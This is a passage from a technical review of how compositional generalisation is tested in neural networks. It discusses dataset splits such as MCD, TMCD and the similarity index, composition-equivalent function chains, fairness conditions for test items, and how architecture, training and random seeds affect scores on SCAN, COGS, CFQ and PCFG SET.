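| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
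| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Keysers and colleagues chose the networks' settings, such as the learning rate, on a random split of CFQ. If they had used examples distributed like the MCD test set, the settings would have carried information about the test.

More training data did not seem to solve the problem. On CFQ's random split, the networks stayed above 95% accuracy even with a tenth of the training questions, but on the harder splits accuracy leveled off at around 80,000 training questions.

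The errors fit the idea that unfamiliar compounds are the problem. All three networks failed in every run on "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?" The training set has 1,432 questions of the form "Did … edit and direct …?", with two verbs, and 909 of the form "Did … direct M0 and M1?", with two objects, but none with both. One wrong query checked whether the director had edited M0 and directed both films, but not whether he had edited M1. Omissions like this were the most common error on the first MCD split.

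To test whether compound divergence predicts accuracy in general, Keysers and colleagues made splits with target divergences from zero to the maximum in steps of 0.1, with at least three splits at each step and an atom divergence of no more than 0.02. On CFQ, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. The divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R²), whereas the difference in length between training and test examples explained 11% to 22%. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2, perhaps because SCAN is a simpler task, and then declined.

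This is strong evidence that new compounds are hard for these networks, but the MCD splits don't isolate novelty perfectly, because their training examples are shorter on average than their test examples. On CFQ, the average training query was 73% to 84% as long as the average test query, depending on the split.

Compound divergence also doesn't determine how hard a split is. The three MCD splits of CFQ have almost the same divergence, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first one. They averaged 15% to 19% over all three, so they must have averaged roughly 10% on the other two.

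*Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports the same problem for a different task, working out which word in a sentence depends on which. The parser Stanza scored 99.89% on a random split, and its accuracy tended to fall as compound divergence rose. However, it did better on splits with a target divergence of 0.4 than on those at 0.2 or 0.3, and its scores varied considerably among splits with equal divergence. The MCD splits that were hardest for Stanza also differed from those that were hardest for the Universal Transformer tested by Keysers and colleagues. In experiments from 2026, higher divergence sometimes even went with higher accuracy. A score on one MCD split is therefore weak evidence, and an average over several is better.

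### Questions written by people

The method of Keysers and colleagues needs the rules that generate both the question and the query. Nobody has such rules for questions that people wrote, but the queries are in a formal language with a known grammar. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, therefore take atoms and compounds from the queries alone. In FunQL, a query language, `longest` and `river` are atoms and `longest(river)` is a compound. Shaw and colleagues keep the same formula for compound divergence, with α = 0.1, and call the results target maximum compound divergence (TMCD) splits, where "target" means the output, here the query.

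The search begins with a random split and swaps examples between the training and test sets until every atom occurs at least once in training. It then keeps swapping pairs of examples when doing so increases compound divergence and leaves every atom in training, and stops when it can't find any more such pairs.

TMCD splits have a looser condition on atoms than MCD splits. Each atom needs to occur only once in training, so a network may fail on a test question because it has barely learned one of the atoms. The search also ignores the wording of the questions. People can phrase the same request very differently, so a test question may be hard because of its phrasing even when its output compounds are familiar. Shaw and colleagues accept this mixture of difficulties because they want to test whether a system can handle new combinations and the variety of human language together. In their experiments,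 TMCD splits could be much harder than template splits.

### Images and the similarity index

An image of a simple object is also a combination of attributes, such as size, shape and colour, each with a limited number of values. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues propose a way to split image datasets by how close the test images are to the training images. The images must be labelled with their attributes, and the network's task is to name the value of each attribute.

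Suppose the images vary in size, colour and shape, and the test image shows a small blue cube. In an easy split, only that combination is missing from training. The training set still includes small cubes in other colours, small blue balls and large blue cubes, so the nearest training images share two attributes with the test image. In a harder split, the training set has no small cubes, no small blue objects and no blue cubes, so every training image shares at most one attribute with the test image.

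Camposampiero and colleagues express this with a compositional similarity index, c. Every test image shares at least c attribute values with its nearest training image, and the hardest test images share only c. If there are I attributes in total, the possible values of c form a ladder:

- At c = 0, test images contain attribute values that never occur in training, such as a new colour. This is extrapolation, not composition.
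- At c = 1, every value occurs in training, but the hardest test images don't share even a pair of values with any training image.
- From c = 2 to c = I − 1, the test images share larger groups of values with training images.
- At c = I, every combination occurs in training, as in a random split.

A network can pass the easier test, c = 2, without having learned the attributes separately. Suppose it treats "small cube" as a single pattern. At c = 2 it can still label the small blue cube, because it has seen small cubes and only the colour is different. At c = 1 there are no small cubes in training, so it has no such pattern to use.

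To make a split, Camposampiero and colleagues number the values of each attribute and choose a threshold for each attribute. Then, for every group of c + 1 attributes, they move an image from the training set to the test set if its values reach the thresholds on all the attributes in the group. In one of their examples, five images have the values (0,3,2), (2,4,0), (3,4,2), (1,1,1) and (1,3,2), and the thresholds for the first two attributes are 2 and 1. The images (2,4,0) and (3,4,2) reach both thresholds, so they go to the test set. If c = 1, this step is repeated for the other two pairs of attributes, whereas c = 2 requires only one step, which checks all three attributes together.

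The new procedure needs only one training run per architecture, however many attributes there are, because it holds out all the groups at once. Earlier researchers who wanted a strict test held out combinations of two attributes at a time and trained a new network for each pair. Six attributes make 15 pairs, which means 15 training runs for each architecture, and the number rises combinatorially with more attributes and larger groups.

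The one-run method leaves less training data because it withholds about 40% of the images, whereas the pairwise tests withhold 10% of the combinations. Accuracy at c = 1 was 11.6 points lower on average than in the pairwise tests, but the broad differences between types of network were the same.

### What 5,000 vision models show

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models, over 3,600 of them for the pairwise comparison. They used six datasets: dSprites (flat shapes), I-RAVEN (shapes from visual puzzles), Cars3D (computer models of cars), Shapes3D (coloured solids in a room), MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robot arm) and CLEVR (computer-generated solids). An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right. These are the average test accuracies of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, over three seeds:

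| Dataset | Attributes | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 4 | 0% | 21% | 87% | 98% | – | – |
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 0% | 11% | 18% | – | – | – |
| Cars3D | 3 | 0% | 34% | 51% | – | – | – |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 0% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| MPI3D | 6 | 0% | 42% | 56% | 95% | 66% | 96% |
| CLEVR | 4 | 0% | 25% | 45% | 72% | – | – |

On familiar combinations, the same network scored between 91% and 100%. The zeros at c = 0 are expected because each test image there has at least one value that the network never had to predict in training. Above c = 0, accuracy mostly rises with c, from 21% to 98% on dSprites.

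There are exceptions. On MPI3D, nearly all the networks did much worse at c = 4 than at c = 3. On dSprites, the larger of two Swin Transformers (Transformers for images) fell from 95% at c = 2 to 60% at c = 3. One possible reason is that the thresholds change along with c. Camposampiero and colleagues had to vary them to keep about 60% of the images for training at every level. On Shapes3D, the held-out range covers three of the ten floor colours at c = 1 and eight at c = 4. They acknowledge that the size, number and position of the held-out blocks can also affect difficulty.

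The procedure also doesn't balance the parts between training and test, whereas the method of Keysers and colleagues does. On Shapes3D, where all combinations are equally common, the thresholds for c = 1 put the three held-out floor colours in about 15% of the training images and 50% of the test images. The formula for atom divergence, applied to all five attributes, gives about 0.075, which is close to the value for SCAN's "jump" split and well above the 0.02 limit. So part of the difficulty at c = 1 may come from values that are rare in training.

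Too little training doesn't fully explain the low scores at c = 1. In a separate pairwise experiment, up to 240 times as much training failed to produce a general solution. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, generally did worse than the same networks trained from scratch. The design of the network made a bigger difference. Using a separate network for each attribute raised accuracy by an average of 21 points over the best ordinary design, but added three to six times as many parameters as the original network had. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore separated only the first layer and shared the rest. This added 6% to 16% to the parameter count and improved on ResNet-18 by an average of 23 points. Even so, separate networks reached only 47% on Cars3D and 54% on CLEVR at c = 1.

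The results make earlier studies of images hard to compare, because some used c = 1 and others c = I − 1, usually without stating it as a choice. Depending on c, a study of ResNet-18 on dSprites could report that the network fails at composition, with 21%, or that it succeeds, with 98%. Camposampiero and colleagues recommend taking c into account when designing new experiments and interpreting old ones.

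Two tests with the same c can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which attributes they combine. In the pairwise tests, which all had c = 1, ResNet-18 averaged 90% on Shapes3D. On dSprites, where the only pair was shape and size, it scored 0% on the held-out combinations and 100% on familiar ones. This pair was also difficult on the other datasets that had both attributes. Like compound divergence, c measures how unfamiliar a combination looks, which may not match how much the required computation differs.

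## When is a test item both new and answerable?

The methods for splitting a dataset treat a combination as new if it is absent or rare in the training data. But two combinations can look different and still require the same computation, so a network may get a "new" item right by repeating a computation it has already learned. An item can also be so unfamiliar that the training data doesn't determine its answer, in which case researchers can learn little about the network from a low score.

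### Chains that compute the same function

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, studied one of the simplest kinds of composition, a chain of functions in which each takes the output of the one before. The functions, which they call modules, do things like sorting the letters of a string alphabetically. The network gets the function names and a string, and has to output the result. The test chains use functions from training in orders that never occur there.

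Two chains F and F′ are composition equivalent if F(x) = F′(x) for every input x in the set under study. The simplest cases involve an identity function, which returns its input unchanged. For example, "sort, identity, shift" and "identity, sort, shift" are different chains that always give the same result. Similarly, in SCAN, "walk twice" and "walk and walk" have the same translation.

Other equivalences are less obvious. Take three functions from the experiments: "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most common letter, or the alphabetically first one if there is a tie. They can form a chain in six orders, with these results for two example strings:

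| Order of the functions | banana | pepper |
|---|---|---|
| filter, sort, mode | a | e |
| filter, mode, sort | a | e |
| sort, filter, mode | a | e |
| sort, mode, filter | a | (nothing) |
| mode, sort, filter | a | (nothing) |
| mode, filter, sort | a | (nothing) |

The position of "sort" doesn't affect the result, so the six chains fall into two groups. Chains with "filter" before "mode" return the most common vowel, while chains with "mode" before "filter" return the most common letter if it is a vowel, and otherwise nothing. All six agree on strings like "banana", whose most common letter is a vowel, so Pruthi and colleagues count even chains from different groups as approximately equivalent.

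Suppose the training set contains "filter, sort, mode" and "filter, mode, sort", and the test set contains "sort, filter, mode". A network could learn to return the most common vowel whenever these three names appear with "filter" before "mode". It would then get the test chain right without learning what any function does on its own.

Pruthi and colleagues measure this overlap with the degree of shared equivalences:

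δ = (number of test chains with an equivalent chain in training) / (number of test chains)

If six of ten test chains have an equivalent in training, δ is 0.6. Only the other four require a function the network has never had to compute.

### Accuracy with and without equivalent chains

Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on two sets of functions. The first set has six lookup tables, each of which replaces every letter of the alphabet with a different one chosen at random. No two chains of these functions gave the same results on 1,000 random strings. The second set has six string functions: "sort", "filter", "mode", "shift" (replace each letter with the next one), "concatenate" (join two strings) and "union" (join two strings and drop repeated letters). Different chains of these functions often give the same output. For example, "concatenate" and "union" do so when no letter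 occurs twice.

Direct models were trained only on the final answer, while step-by-step models were trained on the output of every function in the chain. Both were trained on 80% of the possible chains of a given length, from two to six functions, and tested on the rest. They scored 90–100% on new strings when they had trained on the chain, so unfamiliar strings can't explain much of their failures on the held-out chains. The scores are exact-match accuracies, averaged over five random seeds.

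On the lookup tables, the direct models scored 0% on new chains of every length, even those of only two functions. Transformers with 12 layers instead of three showed the same pattern. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Pruthi and colleagues then padded every chain to a length of seven with identity functions, and the direct models became nearly perfect too. The lookup tables were no easier, but a test chain could now have equivalents in training that differed only in the position of the padding.

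Pruthi and colleagues measured the effect more precisely using chains of six string functions. They varied δ while keeping the size of the test set constant, by swapping about half the members of a class of equivalent test chains with members of a training class. The direct models' accuracy rose from about 0% with no sharing to roughly 80% with full sharing. Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained model from Google, showed the same effect after further training on the task.

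Accuracy did not rise in proportion to the share of test chains that had equivalents in training. It was only about 10% when half of the test chains had them, and 45% when 70% did. A direct model therefore needs a shared equivalence to succeed, but having one does not guarantee success. Some classes have only four to six members, which leaves few for training. In a similar experiment with lookup tables and an identity function, the models needed four or five members of a class in training before they could handle the others.

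These results depend on finding the equivalences in the first place. For the string functions, Pruthi and colleagues ran each pair of chains on 1,000 random inputs and recorded how often the outputs matched. They linked two chains if the share of matches exceeded a threshold, and treated all chains connected by links as one class. Their threshold was 1%, so even chains that rarely agree ended up in the same class. They also tried higher thresholds:

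| Share of matching outputs needed to link two chains | Accuracy at δ = 0 | Accuracy at δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

If two chains count as equivalent only when they agree on at least 95% of inputs, a pair that agrees on 90% counts as unrelated. One chain can be in the training set and the other in the test set without adding to the measured overlap. A benchmark designer who removed only near-exact duplicates would see 84% accuracy on supposedly new chains, but much of that accuracy would come from weaker equivalences with training chains.

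A drawback of the low threshold is that chains in the same class tend to have the same endings. Members of one large class usually end in "union" or "concatenate" followed by "shift". A split that keeps whole classes apart can therefore keep particular endings out of training, which could lower accuracy for a different reason. The lookup-table result doesn't have this problem, since the direct models scored 0% there on random splits of the chains.

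### Whether functions keep their places

The step-by-step models did well when training and test chains had the same length, but much worse when the test chains were much longer or shorter than the training chains. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this mainly to module coverage, the extent to which each function occurs in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training and test. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If pᵢ is the share of function i at some position in the test chains and qᵢ its share at that position in training, then

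D = Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The position-wise shift is the average of D over all positions in the chain. The pair-wise shift applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring functions. Suppose only "sort" and "shift" come first, and "sort" does so in 90% of training chains but 10% of test chains. Then D = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.76 for the first position. D is 0 if the training and test shares are identical, and infinite if a function occupies a position in the test that it never occupies in training.

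Atom divergence, the measure Keysers and colleagues use to keep the parts balanced, would not detect this shift. Each of the six functions occurs once in every chain of six, so their frequencies are the same whatever their positions. Compound divergence would partly reflect the shift, but designers of MCD splits try to maximize compound divergence.

As the position-wise shift grew, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of network and both sets of functions. Part of the fall came from having fewer distinct chains, because strongly biased sampling left as few as 50 in a set instead of 360. Pruthi and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the models with others trained on equally few chains without a shift. The correction reduced the effect of the shift on the string functions but did not remove it, and made almost no difference on the lookup tables. Pair-wise shifts did less harm on the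 lookup tables, where accuracy held up until some pairs were missing from training altogether.

Equivalences worsened the effect of poor coverage. They also gave the step-by-step models a shortcut, a regularity in the data that leads to right answers without the ability under test. On the string functions, these models often wrote a wrong intermediate result but still gave the right final answer. This never happened on the lookup tables, where final-answer accuracy equaled accuracy on the whole sequence of steps.

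### Programs written by people

LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from coding websites, with several solutions to each. One of its tasks is to predict a program's output for a given input. Two solutions to the same problem are composition equivalent because they compute the same function, often in very different ways.

Pruthi and colleagues tested how having solutions in the training data affects the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They picked nine problems with six solutions each and trained the model further on 100,000 examples of the task. These examples included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy rose substantially as more problems had solutions in the training set, but only minimally when none did. The pattern was the same when random strings replaced the function names, so the model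 wasn't just matching names to answers.

Not every problem followed the pattern. The model did reasonably well on "distanceTraveled" only after training on other solutions to it, but it improved on "minLength" even without them. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the training set contained a similar function under another name. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains, because solutions used different libraries and they couldn't control the length or structure of real programs. They also assume that Llama had not been trained to predict program outputs during pretraining, and offer its score before the extra training as evidence.

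Pruthi and colleagues conclude that researchers should count a test combination as unseen only if it computes a function that no training combination computes. By this standard, some earlier successes of direct models may result from how the benchmark was built. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) had found limited but non-zero accuracy on lookup tables. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this accuracy to identity padding and to an average that included chains from the training set.

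The experiments cover only chains, and Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to branching structures such as sentences. The definition is also hard to apply to ordinary software, because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function. A designer therefore has to rely on sampled inputs and a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the result from 4% to 84%.

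### What the training data must contain

A chain of functions can be new in this sense and still be unanswerable, for example if one of the functions never occurred in training. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a condition that guarantees an answer. It uses a baseline learner that knows how the parts of each example fit together and is given the correct result of every step in training. The learner memorises the output of each function for each input it sees, then answers a new example by looking up each step, from the innermost parts outwards. A training set is fair if this learner gets a perfect score, which it does if training includes every function with every input it could receive.

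Their example uses eight logical sentences, such as T ⇒ ¬F, built from true (T), false (F) and three operations. The sign ¬ turns true into false and false into true, and ε leaves the value as it is. The arrow ⇒ ("if … then") gives false only for T ⇒ F. Four of the sentences are enough for training:

| Training sentence | Inner step | Outer step |
|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
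| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |

The training set covers both inputs to ¬, both inputs to ε and all four input pairs to ⇒. For the test sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T = F in the third row and T ⇒ F = F in the first, so the answer is false. Without the third row, it would have no entry for ¬T.

A fair test can still be very hard. Geiger and colleagues built one in which a network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contain several words like "every", "no" and "not", which interact in complicated ways. Because the fairness condition assumes that the learner gets the result of each step, all six networks were also trained on these intermediate results. The baseline learner got everything right. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing gives 33%, although one of them,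 an LSTM, reached 98% on its training data. Two networks designed to combine the two sentences phrase by phrase scored 80% and 90%. All six networks failed when they were trained without the intermediate results, but the test was then no longer fair by the definition.

By this condition, the direct models in the lookup-table experiment also got their 0% on an unfair test, because they never received an intermediate result. The step-by-step models had the information they needed.

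The condition may be too strict, however, because the right answer can follow from the training data even without intermediate results. Suppose A, B, C and D are four of the lookup tables, the test chain is "A then D", and training includes "A then C", "B then C" and "B then D". If "A then C" turns k into t and "B then C" turns m into t, then A must turn k into the same letter that B turns m into, because C never turns two different letters into the same one. So "A then D" must turn k into whatever "B then D" turns m into. A solver who knew that the names stand for tables applied in order could work this out.

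### The dispute over "the cake on the table burned"

Most of the argument over the fairness condition concerns the structural case in COGS where phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. All the original networks scored 0% on it. Under Geiger and colleagues' condition, a new noun in the subject position is fair, because all simple noun phrases have the same kind of logical form. A noun with a prepositional phrase has a different kind, and the training data never combine that kind with the rule that joins a subject to a verb, so the case is unfair. Moisio and colleagues point out that the other two structural cases in COGS also fail the condition.

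Wu, Manning and Potts had already suggested in *ReCOGS* that the subject case might be unfair, because a learner could reasonably infer from the training data that such phrases belong only in objects. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts made the argument more strongly in *Distinguishing Fair from Unfair Compositional Generalization Tasks* (2025). They called the case ill-posed and drew a fundamental distinction between lexical and structural cases. As Moisio and colleagues summarise it, their evidence has three parts:

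- Lexical cases become harder if the test word no longer occurs in the same contexts as other words of its class.
- The structural case becomes easier if some of the test sentences are in the training set.
- Pretrained models, which have met such subjects in ordinary text, have no trouble with it.

Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that these structural cases are harder than these lexical ones. They also find the original condition ambiguous, because Geiger and colleagues call a property "sufficient for fairness" but soon refer to a "minimal requirement". Moisio and colleagues accept that the property is sufficient but not that it is necessary, since if it were, nobody could expect structural generalisation from any model. In their own experiments, networks trained on more varied noun phrases, but still on no subjects of this kind, often got the case right.

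One argument that a test item can be both new and answerable is that people understand sentences with unfamiliar structures. For example, few readers will have seen a sentence whose subject is "the fact that" followed by a detailed account of a hedgehog's evening, but most will understand it. This example is weaker than it seems, because English readers have seen thousands of complicated subjects, while a network trained on COGS has seen no subject containing a prepositional phrase.

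Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, came closer to the conditions of the test. Kim, who had designed COGS with Linzen, taught English-speaking adults a language of eight invented words with verb-subject-object order. Participants learned to describe videos of moving shapes. One word was an adjective, which in training followed only the object. They then had to describe videos in which both the subject and the object had the property, or only the subject did.

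In the first experiment the adjective meant "blue". Of 68 participants, 26 learned the training examples perfectly, and they put the adjective on the subject in 88% of their answers to the new kind of video. But English speakers say "the blue star" whether the star is the subject or the object, so the participants may have carried over a habit from English. So in the second experiment the adjective meant that the collision had cracked a shape. English can express this kind of result for an object, as in "wipe the table clean", but not for the subject of such a sentence. The rate fell to 68% among the 55 participants who had learned the examples. Of these, 27 always extended the adjective to subjects and seven never did.

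These results support the claim that people prefer the broader rule even when the data allow both. The evidence has limits, some of which Kim and Smolensky acknowledge. They tested adjectives because only 10% of pilot participants learned a version with prepositional phrases instead, and they analysed only the successful learners, who were fewer than half of the participants. The participants were also adults who already knew at least one language in which subjects and objects take the same kinds of phrase, whereas a network that starts from random weights has no such experience.

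The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the test. Wu and colleagues want the training data to single out one answer. For Kim and Smolensky, the point of the test is that the data allow more than one answer, so the learner's choice reveals its biases. They consider the test fair as long as researchers are interested in human-like generalisation. On either view, a score of 0% on this case shows that the network doesn't share a preference that most successful human learners in these experiments had, but it is not evidence that the network failed to apply a rule its training data had established.

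### Variable names that never occur in training

The other two structural cases in COGS have a more basic problem, because their formulas need higher variable numbers than any in training. COGS numbers its variables by word position, and both cases test deeper nesting than in training. Each extra level, such as "that Lucas saw" or "on the table", adds three words, so the sentences become longer than any in training.

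A person who has written x18 and x19 can go on to x20, but the networks treat each number as a separate symbol with no built-in relation to the others. If a number never occurs in a training formula, training only makes the network less likely to output it. Moisio and colleagues describe both of the deeper-nesting cases in COGS as practically impossible for sequence-to-sequence networks and exclude them from their experiments, which leaves COGS with one usable structural case. They exclude three deeper-nesting cases in SLOG for the same reason.

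The two cases make up 2,000 of the 21,000 items in the COGS generalisation set. A network that cannot answer any of them but gets everything else right scores about 90%. Unseen numbers may not explain every failure. Kim and Linzen's networks also failed at three to five levels of nesting, where some sentences may be short enough to need only familiar numbers. In *ReCOGS*, variable names no longer depend on word position, but the task remained very difficult for networks in 2023.

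## Why do scores differ between architectures and between training runs?

A Transformer scored 35% on the COGS generalisation set in 2020. In 2021, another with the same basic design scored 81% on the same sentences and formulas. The researchers had mainly changed how long the network trained and how it represented its input. Part of the disagreement over whether neural networks can generalise compositionally comes from choices like these, which are separate from the test.

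### What the designs make easy or hard

An LSTM has only its hidden state as memory, a convolutional network combines neighbouring words, and a Transformer connects every word directly to every other. These differences affect scores, but the ranking changes from one split to another. *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) lists results for all three on SCAN. A convolutional network got 69% on the "jump" split in 2019, where the best LSTM had got 1%. On the length split, the convolutional network got 0% and the overall-best LSTM got 14%. A Transformer got 0% on "jump" and about 20% on length.

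Li and colleagues also give scores for HINT, a task in which a network must work out the value of an arithmetic expression such as (3+2)×8 without seeing any intermediate results. With typed symbols as input, an LSTM averaged 59% and a Transformer 62%. A GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, averaged only 43%, so the gap between the two recurrent networks was much larger than the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer. All three scored between 10% and 13% on expressions of familiar length whose values were larger than any in training.

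A Transformer processes all words in parallel, so it has no information about their order unless its designers add it. The original design adds a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's absolute position. A relative encoding instead gives the attention operation the distance between two words, so neighbouring words get the same position information anywhere in a sequence.

The choice of position encoding matters most when test outputs are longer than training outputs. A network with absolute positions tends to learn where training outputs ended and to stop there at test time. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) trained Transformers on SCAN commands whose outputs had up to 26 actions and tested them on commands with longer outputs. The version with absolute positions averaged 30% accuracy and the one with relative positions 72%. A version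 with relative positions and the same weights in every layer reached 100%.

At SCAN's original cutoff of 22 actions, the same network got only 20%. A command such as "jump around right thrice" takes 24 actions, so the training set has no command that combines "walk", "look", "run" or "jump" with "around … thrice". By SCAN's grammar, 3,144 of the 3,920 test commands contain such a phrase, which matches the 80% that Csordás and colleagues report. A network that got all of these wrong and everything else right would score 19.8%. Very different networks repeatedly score close to 20% on this split, and this gap in the training data may explain many of those scores.

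No position encoding is best for every task. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) tested seven on 12 tasks. A small Transformer scored 0.5% with absolute positions on adding numbers longer than those in training, and 99% with one relative encoding. That relative encoding scored 1% on writing a sequence out twice. Another relative encoding scored 49% on that task but failed at addition. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) describes a 2023 study in which Transformers without explicit position encoding did best on SCAN and on copying and reversing sequences.

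In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has its own weights, so a layer may learn only the operations that training required at that depth. If all layers share their weights, an operation learned once is available at every depth. Sharing should therefore help on PCFG SET, where inputs consist of nested operations. In experiments by Csordás and colleagues, it raised accuracy on the PCFG SET productivity split from 65% to 78% and on the systematicity split from 87% to 93%, but it slightly lowered accuracy on COGS. Ontañón and colleagues also found that sharing helped on PCFG SET and tended to hurt on COGS.

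A copy decoder, which can copy a symbol from the input instead of choosing one from the whole vocabulary, made a larger difference on COGS. In experiments by Ontañón and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of a network with absolute positions from 18% to 52%. But accuracy can fall on some types of sentence even when the total rises. One network with a copy decoder, relative positions, shared weights and more layers scored 48% in total, against 28% for the basic network. On sentences like "Jane shipped the cake to John", whose verb had appeared in training only in the form "Jane shipped John the cake", it scored zero, while the basic network scored 82%.

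### Training choices

Csordás and colleagues took the Transformers that other researchers had published as baselines and revised their settings. These are the scores before and after:

| Test | Earlier Transformers, 2019–2020 | Best Transformer of Csordás and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| COGS | 35% | 81% |
| PCFG SET, systematicity | 72% | 96% |
| PCFG SET, productivity | 50% | 85% |
| SCAN, outputs longer than 26 actions | 0% | 100% |
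| CFQ, longer outputs | about 66% | 81% |
| CFQ, MCD splits | 19% | 20% |

Some of the gains came from training longer, with no change to the network. On PCFG SET, training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised accuracy on the productivity test from 50% to 65% and on the systematicity test from 72% to 87%. On COGS, switching off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code raised accuracy from 35% to 65%.

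Early stopping is a standard way to decide when to end training. Kim and Linzen checked the network every 500 steps on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training, and stopped after five checks in a row without improvement. Their validation examples came from the same distribution as the training examples. A network soon gets nearly all of these right, which leaves little room for improvement, but accuracy on new combinations was still rising at that point. In some of the runs that Csordás and colleagues tracked, early stopping would have selected a network with less than half of its final generalisation accuracy.

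The same problem affects every other setting that researchers choose with a random validation set. A Transformer adds its word vectors to its position vectors, so the relative size of the two matters. Transformers averaged 80% on the COGS generalisation set with one way of scaling these vectors and 62% with no scaling. Both versions scored 100% on the random validation set, so researchers could not have used it to choose between them.

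Choosing a network by loss instead of accuracy can be worse. The loss, which training reduces, is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. On the generalisation examples of CFQ and COGS, loss and accuracy rose together. The network got more answers right but became more confident in its remaining mistakes, which raised the loss more than the new correct answers lowered it.

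Csordás and colleagues recommend that future datasets include a validation set of new combinations and a test set that is perhaps harder. Most of the datasets they used had no such validation set, so they had to study the effect of their choices on the generalisation examples. Their scores are probably somewhat too high as a result. Tuning on a random split, as Keysers and colleagues did for CFQ, avoids this problem but may select settings that suit only familiar combinations.

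Changes in training can also make earlier comparisons of architectures unreliable. On PCFG SET's productivity test, Hupkes and colleagues' Transformer beat their LSTM by 20 points. Csordás and colleagues then raised the Transformer's score by 35 points with better settings, but they didn't retune the LSTM, so these results don't show how large the gap between the two architectures is.

Scores can even depend on the programming library used to implement the model. Ontañón and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of their results when they re-implemented their Transformer in a different library. By default, the new version drew its starting weights from a different distribution and applied a normalising step before each operation instead of after it. They reproduced the results after changing these defaults to match the original.

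### Depth and size

Adding layers to a network also adds parameters (adjustable weights), so a deeper network may do better only because it is bigger. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of depth and size in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*. They built Transformers with different numbers of layers but a fixed total of 41, 134 or 374 million parameters, making part of each layer narrower as they added layers. They trained each model to predict the next word on about 131 billion words and word fragments of web text, then trained it further on four tests, including COGS.

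Petty and colleagues found that deeper networks generalised better, but accuracy stopped improving at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography with matching database queries. The deeper networks were also better at predicting text, which might have explained their advantage. But they still generalised better when the researchers compared networks from moments in training when they predicted text equally well. The gain on COGS was largely confined to lexical cases, and even the deepest networks of the largest size systematically failed on the structural ones.

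Larger networks do not reliably score higher. Ontañón and colleagues found that size helped on PCFG SET but not on most of their arithmetic and copying tasks. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarises a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, who tested pretrained models of increasing size on translating sentences into formal representations. When they trained the models further on the task, larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. When they instead put worked examples in the input, larger models did better than smaller ones, but still worse than smaller models with further training.

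### The same network, trained again

In *Memorize or generalize?*, Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) measured how much chance matters by training the same small LSTM 50,000 times. The task was to apply lookup tables to strings of three bits. For instance, table g turns 001 into 110 and table c turns 110 into 111, so the correct output for "g, then c" on 001 is 110111, the intermediate result followed by the final one. The networks learned the eight single tables first and then their 64 ordered pairs, with two of the eight possible inputs held out for each pair.

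Most networks mastered the tables and the pairs on the inputs they had seen. On the held-out inputs, the networks averaged 19.6%. About 2% scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%. Liška and colleagues then trained a thousand more networks from the starting weights of one of the best networks, and another thousand from those of one of the worst. The two sets of scores were spread out similarly. They concluded that the starting weights had little effect and that the order of the training examples and weight updates decided the outcome.

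The rare successes also showed a weak form of composition, because the test used new inputs to familiar pairs of tables. In a further experiment, the networks did not generalise well to new pairs. They seem to have treated "g, then c" as the name of a single function.

Scores on COGS also vary between training runs. Csordás and colleagues found that changing the seed from 1 to 2 in Kim and Linzen's published code reduced the Transformer's accuracy to 2.5%, and that even the type of graphics processor affected the result. After they removed early stopping and changed other settings, five runs differed by only about one percentage point.

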